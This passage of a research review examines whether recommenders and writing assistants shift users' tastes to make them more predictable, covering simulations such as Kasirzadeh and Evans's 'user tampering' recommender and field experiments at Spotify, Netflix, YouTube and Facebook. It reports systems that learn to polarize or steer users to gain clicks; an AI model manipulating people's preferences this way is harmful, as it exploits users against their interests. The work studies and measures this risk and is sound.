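| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one small region of the circle. The items users ended up choosing suited their initial tastes no better than items drawn at random. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but much less. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted towards the other peak.

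The reward counted only engagement, not tastes or predictability. Planning ahead was enough for the recommender to find and use the connection between them. Training by interaction also avoids the stored-data objection, because the recommender's own choices affected the engagement it was later rewarded for.

### Estimating the shift and paying to avoid it

A company would want to know about such a shift before releasing a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues tried to use records of past behaviour to learn how tastes change. They generated 10,000 histories of ten recommendations each, using recommenders that chose their mixes largely at random, and trained a neural network on three-quarters of them to predict each user's next choice. They built the network to estimate the user's taste first and then apply a known rule for how tastes lead to choices, which let them read its estimates of taste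 directly.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they gave the network that recommender's first mix, sampled a choice, added it to the history and repeated the process. In the simulation, the network estimated tastes almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules. It overestimated the total of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's three scores, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. But it still ranked this recommender well below the penalized one, so anyone relying on its estimates would have been correctly warned.

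The penalty adds the table's other two scores to the reward, with equal weight. For the long-horizon recommender, this kept users much closer to their initial tastes and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, but it is about 30%, which is larger than the gain from planning ahead. The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on the network's simulated users and then tested it on the "real" ones, where engagement was 5.48.

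The penalty depends on what counts as an undisturbed taste. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, but those also change people's tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. It also compares preferences with a baseline, and accepts that the right baseline varies with culture and a person's stage of development. A music service for teenagers, whose tastes would change a lot anyway, would need a different baseline from a news service for adults.

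### Polarizing users in order to please them

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a similar incentive in political news. The paper uses "user tampering" to mean a recommender changing users' opinions to get more clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender suggests 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only inputs are how many articles it has suggested from each source and how many the user has clicked. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The simulation also includes moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right users. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages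 more than one, up to a limit of 75%. The reverse holds for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

Under this rule, a recommender can get more clicks by provoking users. Suppose, for illustration, that each opposing article raises the chance of a click on a left-wing article by a tenth. Showing the strong left user 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would get less than one click from those seven, but would raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article to 75%. The remaining 23 left-wing articles would then get about 17 clicks. The user also becomes easier to predict, because the irreducible uncertainty about a click on a left-wing article falls from 0.24 to about 0.19.

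The recommender learned this strategy through Q-learning. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the sequence, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the opposite with right-wing users. With centrists, whom the rule did not affect, it matched their tastes. It used the same three phases with partisan users who were not included in its training.

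A much simpler recommender earned a similar reward. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had earned the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further concern, because the learner repeatedly learned to tamper even though a less manipulative policy did about as well. The similar reward also suggests that tampering gained little here, although the comparison is imperfect because the simple recommender polarized some users by accident.

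### Growing alike without any incentive

Recommenders can also narrow or homogenize people's choices when their training doesn't reward changing anyone. Earlier simulations showed this for recommenders that retrain on choices they have already influenced.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user picked one new item based on its place in the recommended list and a good but imperfect idea of how much they would like it. An item in tenth place got about 16% of the weight of an item in first place. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 steps of random suggestions, while others began training after ten steps and retrained at each of the next 90.

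The researchers measured how alike two users' choices were with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. They compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, every method except random recommendation made their choices more alike than the ideal did, and the gap kept growing. Users whose choices were most homogenized also tended to get items that suited them less.

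The cause is that each round of training treats choices as evidence of taste, even though people choose an item partly because it is at the top of the list. The item then moves up other people's lists too. Users' tastes are fixed in the simulation, so no recommender could gain by changing them.

How much this appears to homogenize users depends on how researchers measure it. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) repeated the comparison with another reasonable measure and found that two of the methods made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Some similarity is a sign that a recommender works well, because people with similar tastes will choose similar things if they get good recommendations.

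In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modeled users whose tastes can change, but only one user at a time. Clicking on an item strengthens the user's interest in it and ignoring it weakens that interest, although for some items in their experiments these effects are reversed. They prove that under mild conditions, interest in an item that a service keeps showing eventually becomes extreme. In their simulations, the chance of a click then approaches 0% or 100%, so the user becomes almost perfectly predictable. Even random recommendations had this effect, though slowly. Adding new items at a steady rate prevented this for recommenders that kept exploring.

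This result concerns individual users' tastes narrowing, not users becoming more alike. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) retrained recommenders on simulated shoppers based on Amazon data and found almost the reverse. Individual shoppers bought a wider variety of products, but demand concentrated on a few popular items, and with some recommenders the shoppers' purchases became more alike.

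### Telling incentive from feedback

Both mechanisms can leave people with narrower or more similar habits, so an experimenter can't tell which one caused them from the outcome alone, but the two respond differently to changes in the experiment.

| Change to the experiment | If the recommender exploits an incentive | If the cause is feedback from retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Give no credit for later clicks | Steering weakens or stops | Narrowing continues |
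| Train in a world where tastes cannot change | Recommendations that sacrifice clicks now to change tastes disappear | Recommendations stay much the same |
| Make a different taste the easiest to satisfy | Users move towards the new taste | Users mostly follow early choices and popular items |
| Retrain on choices from randomly selected items | Steering continues | Narrowing weakens |

The second test comes from Kasirzadeh and Evans, who say that a recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different suggestion from the one it would have learned to make if suggestions did not affect tastes. They infer exploitation from the sequence of articles and don't report training a second recommender for comparison. The inference is still persuasive, because the recommender kept showing right-wing articles to left-wing users after it had identified their leaning, so it was probably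 not showing these unpopular articles just to learn about the users.

Carroll and colleagues ran the first test by comparing their two horizons. The myopic recommender still changed users' tastes, so planning explains only the additional shift under the longer horizon. Jiang and colleagues allow a similar comparison between two recommenders that know more than any real system could. One always shows the items that currently interest the user most. The other maximizes long-run engagement by showing the items whose appeal grows fastest with each click. Interests became extreme under both, but much faster under the second.

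The distinction affects which remedy would work. Making a recommender myopic removes the incentive to plan to change people, but doesn't fix the misreading of data in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a recommender that assumes tastes are fixed, and treats the changes the recommender causes as an unintended side effect. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most working recommenders then optimized engagement only myopically. If so, feedback was a more likely cause of any narrowing among their users than deliberate-looking strategies such as the three phases of tampering, unless the companies also selected models for long-run results.

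### Language models as users

Recent simulations often replace hand-written users with language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to simulate about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys. Each simulated buyer had a profile based on a real shopper's purchases, a memory of its latest choices, and a summary of its habits that it updated every five rounds. In each of 15 rounds, a recommender offered every buyer five products, each buyer picked one, and the recommender retrained on those choices.

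The recommenders trained only on recorded purchases, without reinforcement learning, so they were not rewarded for steering buyers. Even so, the range of product categories that buyers saw shrank in almost every comparison.

The type of recommender affected how similar the buyers' recommendations became. For office products, the average Jaccard index between two buyers' lists ended at 0.223 with SASRec, an established system that scores each product separately. Two lists of five products that share two have an index of 0.25. The index ended at 0.064 with OneRec, which generates a code for each product piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders like OneRec usually homogenize less. Their results for toys are less clear. OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four systems tested, at 0.057, while TIGER, the other generative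 system, ended with the least, at 0.014.

These figures describe what buyers saw. How realistically the buyers' habits changed depends on how well a language model imitates a shopper. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that language models simulating social media users often drift towards consensus, whereas real platforms are known for conflict. An experimenter could mistake that drift for homogenization by the recommender. A control group of the same simulated users with random recommendations would help distinguish the two.

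The opposite error is also possible. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) traces polarization in such simulations to the way researchers construct the personas. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes varying a simulation's design before trusting its result. In one case study, 100 simulated users with fixed opinions discuss AI regulation. The researchers change details such as the length of each user's memory and the number of posts in the feed to see whether echo chambers appear or disappear.

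Researchers are also beginning to use simulated users to train recommenders. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders against a learned model of users and compares their total reward over ten rounds. The simulated users' responses depend on their history, which gives a recommender some opportunity to steer them. Learning users' tastes and steering them both raise total reward, so it can't be used to tell whether a recommender is steering. The paper calls its user model a useful proxy for human behaviour, not an oracle.

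### Did the modeller write in the answer?

The most obvious objection to this work is that the researchers decided how tastes change, so the recommenders only found effects that had been built in. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users' tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans designed their simulation so that opposing articles polarize users, and their recommender used those articles to polarize them.

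Recommenders behave differently when simulated users follow other rules. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), users get bored and leave early if they see too much similar content, so a recommender that plans ahead has an incentive to offer variety. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) shows that the drift in some earlier models depends on the assumption that users always click. If users notice their opinions drifting and use the service less, their opinions can return to where they began. In the extreme case they stop using it altogether, but a more moderate strategy limits the drift while letting them keep clicking.

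These simulations can't establish the direction or size of any effect on real people, so the objection holds there. As with Krueger and colleagues' simulations, it has less force against comparisons between training methods, such as Carroll and colleagues' comparison of a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for polarization, but their recommender had to discover from clicks alone that it should first identify a user's side, then show the other side's articles, and only then give the user what they wanted.

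Users' tastes are fixed in Chaney and colleagues' simulations, so their result does not depend on any rule for how tastes change. It requires users to favour items near the top of a list and recommenders to treat those choices as evidence of taste. The amount of homogenization still depends on the measure used.

Carroll and colleagues' method partly avoids the objection because it uses people's behaviour to estimate how their tastes change. It still assumes a rule connecting tastes to choices, and different combinations of tastes may explain the same choices equally well. It also used histories with a wide range of recommendations. A platform that has mostly shown people what it expected them to like would have little record of how they respond to anything else, so its estimates would be least reliable for a recommender that behaves very differently from those it has already used.

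## What studies of working recommenders show

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms already in use can get more clicks by changing what people like than by offering them what they already like. If an algorithm trained to maximize clicks can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", it can then show them items they are likely to click on. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so on his account the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

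Platforms may also have a commercial motive to make their predictions come true. In *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, Shmueli and Tafti (2020) point out that platforms sell forecasts to other businesses. Google's analytics service, for example, estimates how likely a recent website visitor is to buy something there within seven days. A platform that also controls what people see could help such forecasts come true. In one of their examples, a platform predicts mental health risks for the maker of a stress-reduction app. The app maker wants high-risk users to get better, but the platform's prediction error is lower if they get worse. Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence of platforms doing this.

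### Doubts about Russell's claim

In a 2021 forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones do. The post argued that changing people is hard, so noise and the much easier gain from showing people what they already want would each swamp any gain from making them more predictable. The earlier calculation that weak influence yields only a tiny saving supports this. The post also distinguished changing people's tastes from giving them information. A viewer who discovers a chess channel and then watches all its videos has become easier to predict, but may have liked chess all along.

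Another commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm trained for clicks shows them more of it, and this makes them more extreme. In this account, the change in users is a side effect and not the reason that training favours the algorithm. Russell's explanation would be unnecessary if training still produced an algorithm that recommended extreme content when that content had no effect on how predictable people were. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks immediately.

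These doubts are strongest for recommenders that learn only from immediate clicks. A third commenter replied that Facebook had already used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Reinforcement learning can reward a system for later effects.

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook system that decides whether to send or drop each notification. Facebook's earlier models predicted whether someone would click on a notification or have a meaningful interaction because of it. The new system's reward is the person's activity on Facebook, including activity long afterwards, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Facebook retrained the system every day on the behaviour of people who had received its notifications. In a live test, it performed as well as the old system at first and soon did better.

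Engineers could also check whether a task suited this method before training on it. A tool searched for features of a person's situation that the system's actions affected and that also predicted later rewards. If it found none, the engineers could estimate only the immediate return of each action. A recommender can gain by steering people only if such a feature exists, but the feature need not be a taste. It might be how recently someone opened the app.

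So the reply shows that at least one large platform trained a system for long-term results and benefited from it. It doesn't show that the system changed what anyone liked. Some of the gain may have come from learning which people respond well to notifications. Gauci and colleagues say that a similar model for people who manage Facebook pages could identify those likely to stay active if notified. The commenter who raised the example noted that a myopic system might have done as well.

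Little is publicly known about how far ahead today's recommenders plan. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the account of Facebook's 2018 system as the clearest public description of the infrastructure that reinforcement learning needs in a live product. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from what happens to users.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

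Studies of users measure at least four different things, and a change in one does not imply a change in the others.

| Quantity | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| How predictable one person is | The error of a fixed forecaster that sees the same amount of history for everyone |
| How varied one person's consumption is | How widely the person's choices spread across categories |
| How alike different people are | How much their choices overlap |
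| Whether tastes changed | What people choose from an identical menu before and after using the recommender |

A listener who alternates between jazz and classical music has varied habits but is perfectly predictable. A person's consumption can also narrow without any change in taste. Someone whose home page suddenly shows only chess videos may watch nothing else, then go back to football as soon as the page offers it again.

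The most common way to measure predictability is to estimate how uncertain a person's next choice is, given their earlier choices, and convert that uncertainty into a ceiling on prediction accuracy. This is difficult for recommenders because their catalogues are so large. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a study of people's movements typically has hundreds of possible destinations, whereas a recommender can have hundreds of millions of items. The standard method overestimates the ceiling, and newer versions correct this by assuming that each user chooses from a small set of relevant items.

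*Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) cites an analysis of electronic purchases in which people's visits to shops were hard to predict over short periods but regular over long ones. A platform that follows its users for longer may therefore find them more predictable even if it has no effect on them.

### Why rising accuracy proves little

Suppose a viewer chooses a chess video 80% of the time, and a service forecasts the next choice from the share of chess videos among the last n choices. If the choices are independent, its expected squared loss is

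0.16 + 0.16/n.

The loss is 0.20 with four past choices and 0.1616 with a hundred, a fall of 19% even though the viewer hasn't changed. In both cases, 0.16 of the loss is uncertainty that more past choices can't reduce, and the rest is error from having too little data. Shmueli and Tafti list better models and better ways of fitting them as other ways to improve accuracy without changing the user. Richer data can reduce even the 0.16, for instance if the viewer always watches chess on weekdays and the service starts recording the day.

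To show that a recommender made people more predictable, a researcher would need to use the same forecaster with the same amount of history throughout, and to include a comparison group, because people's habits change anyway. *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) followed 1,037 readers who had joined a news service in May. Their reading became less varied between early June and mid-July, with average entropy across topics falling from 0.718 to 0.619. The paper suggests that ranked recommendations contributed. But new readers may sample many topics at first and then settle on a few, and we can't separate the two explanations without a similar group that saw unranked articles.

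### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

A randomized experiment avoids that problem. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed one involving 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, everyone saw a shelf of ten suggested podcasts. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic information. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

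Personalization raised the number of podcasts streamed by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried one. Among those who streamed any, individual listening was less varied, with 11.5% lower entropy across 13 categories. Differences between people were 6.0% larger.

Personalization also changed who listened, which may account for part of the 11.5% figure. Someone who tries a single podcast will usually have a narrow record, and the personalized group may have included more such people. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have streamed a podcast whichever suggestions they received. This group's listening also narrowed, by 0.07 on the entropy scale.

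People who had seen personalized suggestions also behaved differently in parts of the app the experiment had not changed, though the effects there were much smaller.

| Effect of personalization | Home screen | Rest of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Variety within a person | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Differences between people | +14.0% | No significant change |

Holtz and colleagues take the effects in the rest of the app as a sign that personalized suggestions might affect people's preferences. Or people may have searched for a podcast they had first seen on the shelf, which would be the information effect that the forum post described. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues report that the effects faded quickly after the experiment ended and on average people went back to the listening habits they would otherwise have had. That is evidence against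 a lasting change in taste, at least after two weeks of exposure.

The experiment measured how varied each person's listening was and how much listeners resembled one another, which reflect taste only indirectly. It did not measure how well a fixed forecaster could predict each person. Individual listening was narrower and listeners were less alike, a pattern that would help a personalized predictor. But Spotify drew up both sets of suggestions beforehand and didn't update them, so neither could adapt to what listeners did during the experiment. Matching people to podcasts they were likely to enjoy is enough to explain the result.

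### Shops, films and short videos

In a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer with about 1.1 million customers, recommendations reduced the diversity of overall sales. Holtz and colleagues report that the variety of each customer's purchases stayed the same or rose. Both results are the reverse of what they found in their own study. To explain how individual variety can rise while overall diversity falls, they give the example of four people who each buy a different product, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to buy A and B, each person buys two products instead of one, but the group as a whole buys only two different products instead of four.

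The two experiments used different algorithms and recommended different things. The retail study measured diversity by counting products, while the Spotify study counted categories. A listener who moves from one true crime podcast to five has more variety by the first measure but no more by the second. Holtz and colleagues also discuss a third experiment, by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, with a result similar to Spotify's. Personalization on a news site narrowed what each reader consumed, including in sections that were not personalized.

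The largest of these experiments, with 8.5 million users, took place at Netflix. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) measured what happened when the company improved its recommender. People watched more and relied more on recommendations. Viewing moved from the most popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. All the researchers worked for Netflix at the time.

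This goes against the idea that better recommenders steer everyone towards the same hits. But it concerns each title's share of viewing, so it is only indirect evidence of how alike people are. If fans of one hit series split into groups, and each group watched only its own less popular series, viewing would be less concentrated even though each person watched a narrower range. It also doesn't show whether viewers became more predictable or whether their tastes changed.

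Few studies show how a recommender responds over a longer period. One is *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which examined a short-video platform's attempt to get viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. During the campaign week, viewers randomly assigned to receive the boost used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. The increase lasted for several weeks after the boost ended.

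Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. Their response to the campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity content. If so, the campaign made a lasting change to the recommender's estimate of tastes they already had. This would also help explain why the podcast effects faded. Spotify's suggestions had stopped, whereas the video platform kept making recommendations based on its new estimate.

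The experiment's main outcome was time spent on the platform, so it did not directly measure any of the four quantities. Another possible explanation is that the campaign gave some viewers a taste for celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues look for signs of existing demand, such as whether the effect varied with how much of this content people had seen before, but testing preferences before the campaign would have been more direct. Their result shows that a recommender can change people's behaviour for weeks without any plan to do so, by updating on what they watched.

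### Political content on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram

Russell's main example was political extremism, but two well-known studies found little sign of the effect there. In one, published in 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues audited YouTube with automated accounts they called counterfactual bots. The bots first watched the videos that real users had watched. Some then continued along the real user's path, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan content than the real users had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos.

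This suggests that users' own choices explained more of their partisan viewing than the recommender did. But a bot has no tastes to change, so the audit measured where recommendations lead a user with a given history, not whether they change a person's tastes. If YouTube had already shaped the real users' preferences, the histories the bots copied would include those effects.

During the 2020 US election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but after three months their political attitudes and level of polarization had not changed significantly.

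This is the closest of the four quantities to a measure of taste, although political opinions differ from preferences for content. The null result is evidence against large effects within a few months. It is weaker evidence about years of exposure, because most participants had already used an algorithmic feed for a long time, and three months without one might not undo its earlier effects.

### Measuring how far a platform can move people

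These experiments compare particular recommenders. Performative power, mentioned earlier, concerns how far a platform could move its users if it chose to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as the largest average change that any of a firm's available actions would cause:

P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what user u does under the firm's current system, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference between them. For a video site, z might be the hours a person spends watching one genre. If the site could change each viewer's total by two hours on average, its performative power over that genre would be at least two hours.

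A researcher can estimate P without knowing the firm's goals or how its algorithm works. Because P is a maximum over the firm's possible actions, the measured effect of any one action is a lower limit on P. P also depends on which behaviour is measured and which actions are considered, so a firm can have a lot of power over clicks and very little over political opinions.

The experiment mentioned earlier, from Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt's *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for online search. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before they saw them. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

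Google's top result normally got 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and fell by 27 percentage points when the extension swapped it with the third. If the outcome is whether someone clicks the result Google had ranked first, Google's performative power is therefore at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 66% fall cited earlier combined a swap with adverts and shopping boxes, and applied only to the roughly 3% of searches where Google would show such a box.

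Whichever result came first received the most clicks. Predicting that the top result would be the most popular would have been correct under every arrangement tested, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. However, Google's original top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there, so the original order was not arbitrary.

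The researchers contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. More importantly for Russell's claim, the analysis assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect what the same person does in later searches. It measures influence at the moment of choice and was not designed to detect lasting changes in what people like.

### What limits steering in practice

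Users can notice when a service gets worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small partly for this reason. They mention an earlier experiment on Bing that ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. A recommender that gave up many good suggestions now to reshape people's tastes would run the same risk.

Competition makes leaving easier, which is why two interchangeable services had no performative power in the economic model mentioned earlier. Real platforms are rarely interchangeable, because a user who leaves may lose friends, playlists or years of viewing history. Even a monopoly's power has a limit in Hardt and colleagues' model, since people tolerate its demands only up to the value they get from its service.

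Platforms could also let people switch algorithms without leaving the platform. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tests this in an experiment that measures participants' preferences and then gives them personalized recommendations. With an algorithm designed only to benefit the user, participants chose options with a higher expected value to them. On a real platform, this choice could limit steering only if people can recognize which algorithm serves them better.

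Narrow tastes can also be bad for business. Holtz and colleagues cite research on Spotify in which users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. This was a correlation, and it may only show that keen listeners have broader tastes. If variety does keep people subscribed, a company has a reason to make it an explicit goal, as Holtz and colleagues recommend. A recommender trained on long-term subscriptions might also learn to offer variety, as some did when simulated users got bored. But training for long-term results rewards any profitable change in users' tastes, so it encourages variety only if varied tastes are more profitable.

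### Testing Russell's claim directly

The 2021 forum post proposed a simple experiment: give one group of people a recommender and another group none, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first group has become more predictable. The commenter reallyeli objected that this would say nothing about why the algorithm had changed them. A fuller version could address both points by comparing four randomly assigned groups over several months:

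- One group gets suggestions chosen without regard to their history.
- One gets a myopic recommender trained for immediate clicks.
- One gets a recommender trained for clicks over the whole period.
- One gets a recommender that also plans for the whole period, but whose training assumes that its suggestions leave people's tastes unchanged.

As in Schleef's experiment, the researchers would establish everyone's preferences at the start. At the end, they would offer all four groups the same randomly chosen menus, with a short description of every item so that nobody benefited from having discovered it earlier. A forecaster trained on data from other people would then use the same number of each participant's choices from these menus to predict their later ones. The researchers would have to include people who had stopped using the service, since otherwise a recommender that drove away unpredictable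 users would seem to have made people more predictable.

If all three groups with personalized recommenders became more predictable by the same amount, ordinary matching and feedback would be the likely cause. Russell's explanation predicts that the third group would change most, because only its recommender gains from changing users' tastes. It also predicts that this recommender would sometimes pass over the item most likely to get a click in favour of one that makes later clicks more certain, which could be checked in the logs.

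The experiment would need a large but feasible number of people. Suppose the forecaster's average squared loss is 0.2, and individual averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20,000 people in each of two groups, a 1% difference in average loss between the groups would be twice its standard error. Spotify's podcast experiment had more than 400,000 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2%. Outside researchers could recruit 20,000 people, but they would be testing their own recommender. As acknowledged in the forum post, finding no effect would be informative only if the researchers had access to one of the algorithms Russell was writing about, and to as much data as such an algorithm normally has.

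## What studies of writing assistants and chatbots show

Unlike the large recommender experiments, a smaller experiment on phone keyboards used a fixed forecaster to measure how predictable people were. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to caption photographs with and without suggested words.

### Captions written with predictive text

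Each person wrote twelve captions on a touchscreen, four with each of three keyboards. One keyboard always showed the three words a language model rated most likely to come next. Another showed them only when the model's confidence was high, and the third never showed any.

Arnold and colleagues counted a word as predictable if the model would have listed it among its three suggestions before the writer typed the first letter. They applied this test to the finished captions from all three keyboards, so the count depends on what people wrote, not on how they entered it. The table gives averages per caption.

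| Suggestions shown | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Total words | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 | 55% |
| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 | 57% |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 | 61% |

Constant suggestions led people to use about one fewer unpredictable word per caption (1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). The number of predictable words did not clearly change, so people seem to have left words out more than they added predictable ones. Arnold and colleagues imagine someone about to type "green tennis court" who sees the suggestion "tennis" and skips "green". Writers may also have replaced a specific word with a suggested one, such as "hitter" with "man".

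The researchers had trained the model on stored captions and did not update it during the experiment, so it could not learn that influencing writers would improve its accuracy. Even so, the writers' captions became easier for it to predict.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other keyboards. This one was specialized for captions, and its lack of automatic correction may have made the suggestions more attractive. The same people used more unpredictable words when the suggestions were absent, but the experiment didn't test whether their writing habits changed afterwards.

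Later work extends the finding but doesn't directly repeat the experiment. Arnold (2020) reports in a dissertation that suggesting whole phrases made writing more predictable than suggesting single words. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) cites a study of business email in which suggestions led to more "standard" phrases. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who saw AI suggestions about a topic were more likely to cover it in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text the writers had accepted directly. Suggestions can apparently influence both what people write about and how they word it.

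### How an accurate model can narrow what people write

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in stored text, which they cannot alter, so the stored-data objection applies to this stage of training and the narrowing needs another explanation. The simplest explanation is that products reduce a varied prediction to a few typical suggestions.

Suppose 40% of writers would compare time to a river, and the other 60% would split evenly among 30 other comparisons. An accurate model gives "river" a probability of 40%, so a keyboard with room for one suggestion shows "river" to everyone. If half the writers accept it regardless of what they had in mind, the river's share rises to 70%, and the chance that two writers make the same comparison rises from 17% to 49%. The model's first guess is now right 70% of the time instead of 40%, although its training never rewarded it for changing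 what people write.

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, which preserves some variety, but many settings exclude the least likely words. Training on human ratings can narrow the output further. If raters like the river comparison slightly better than the others, a model that maximizes its average rating will use it every time.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model trained only to predict text, or with InstructGPT, a model further trained on human feedback. The essays became less diverse with InstructGPT but not with the base model. This suggests that the feedback training was a cause, but that training rewarded answers that raters liked, which is different from rewarding answers that make users easier to predict.

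The narrowing could also build up over time. Arnold and colleagues warn that text people write with suggestions will become training data for future systems, so even a small bias in word choice could feed back into those systems. The text would become slightly easier to predict with each new model, just as repeated retraining moved the coin from 70% to 75%.

### Better stories that are more alike

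Most recent experiments measure how similar people's work is to other people's, not how predictable each writer is. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser describe one in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. People wrote eight-sentence stories, either alone or with access to up to five short story ideas from an AI model. Doshi and Hauser (2024) reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* that readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable. The gains were largest for less creative writers, but the stories also resembled one another more.

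A model's suggestions can also make one group's writing more like another's. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a study in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about culturally specific subjects with and without suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles of writing, and saved Americans more effort than Indians. A model trained mostly on Western text would produce both results by suggesting what is typical of that text.

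De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found that generative AI had a small effect in making people's work more alike. A shorter version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unaided work about 59% of the time. The effect was strongest when people generated ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises.

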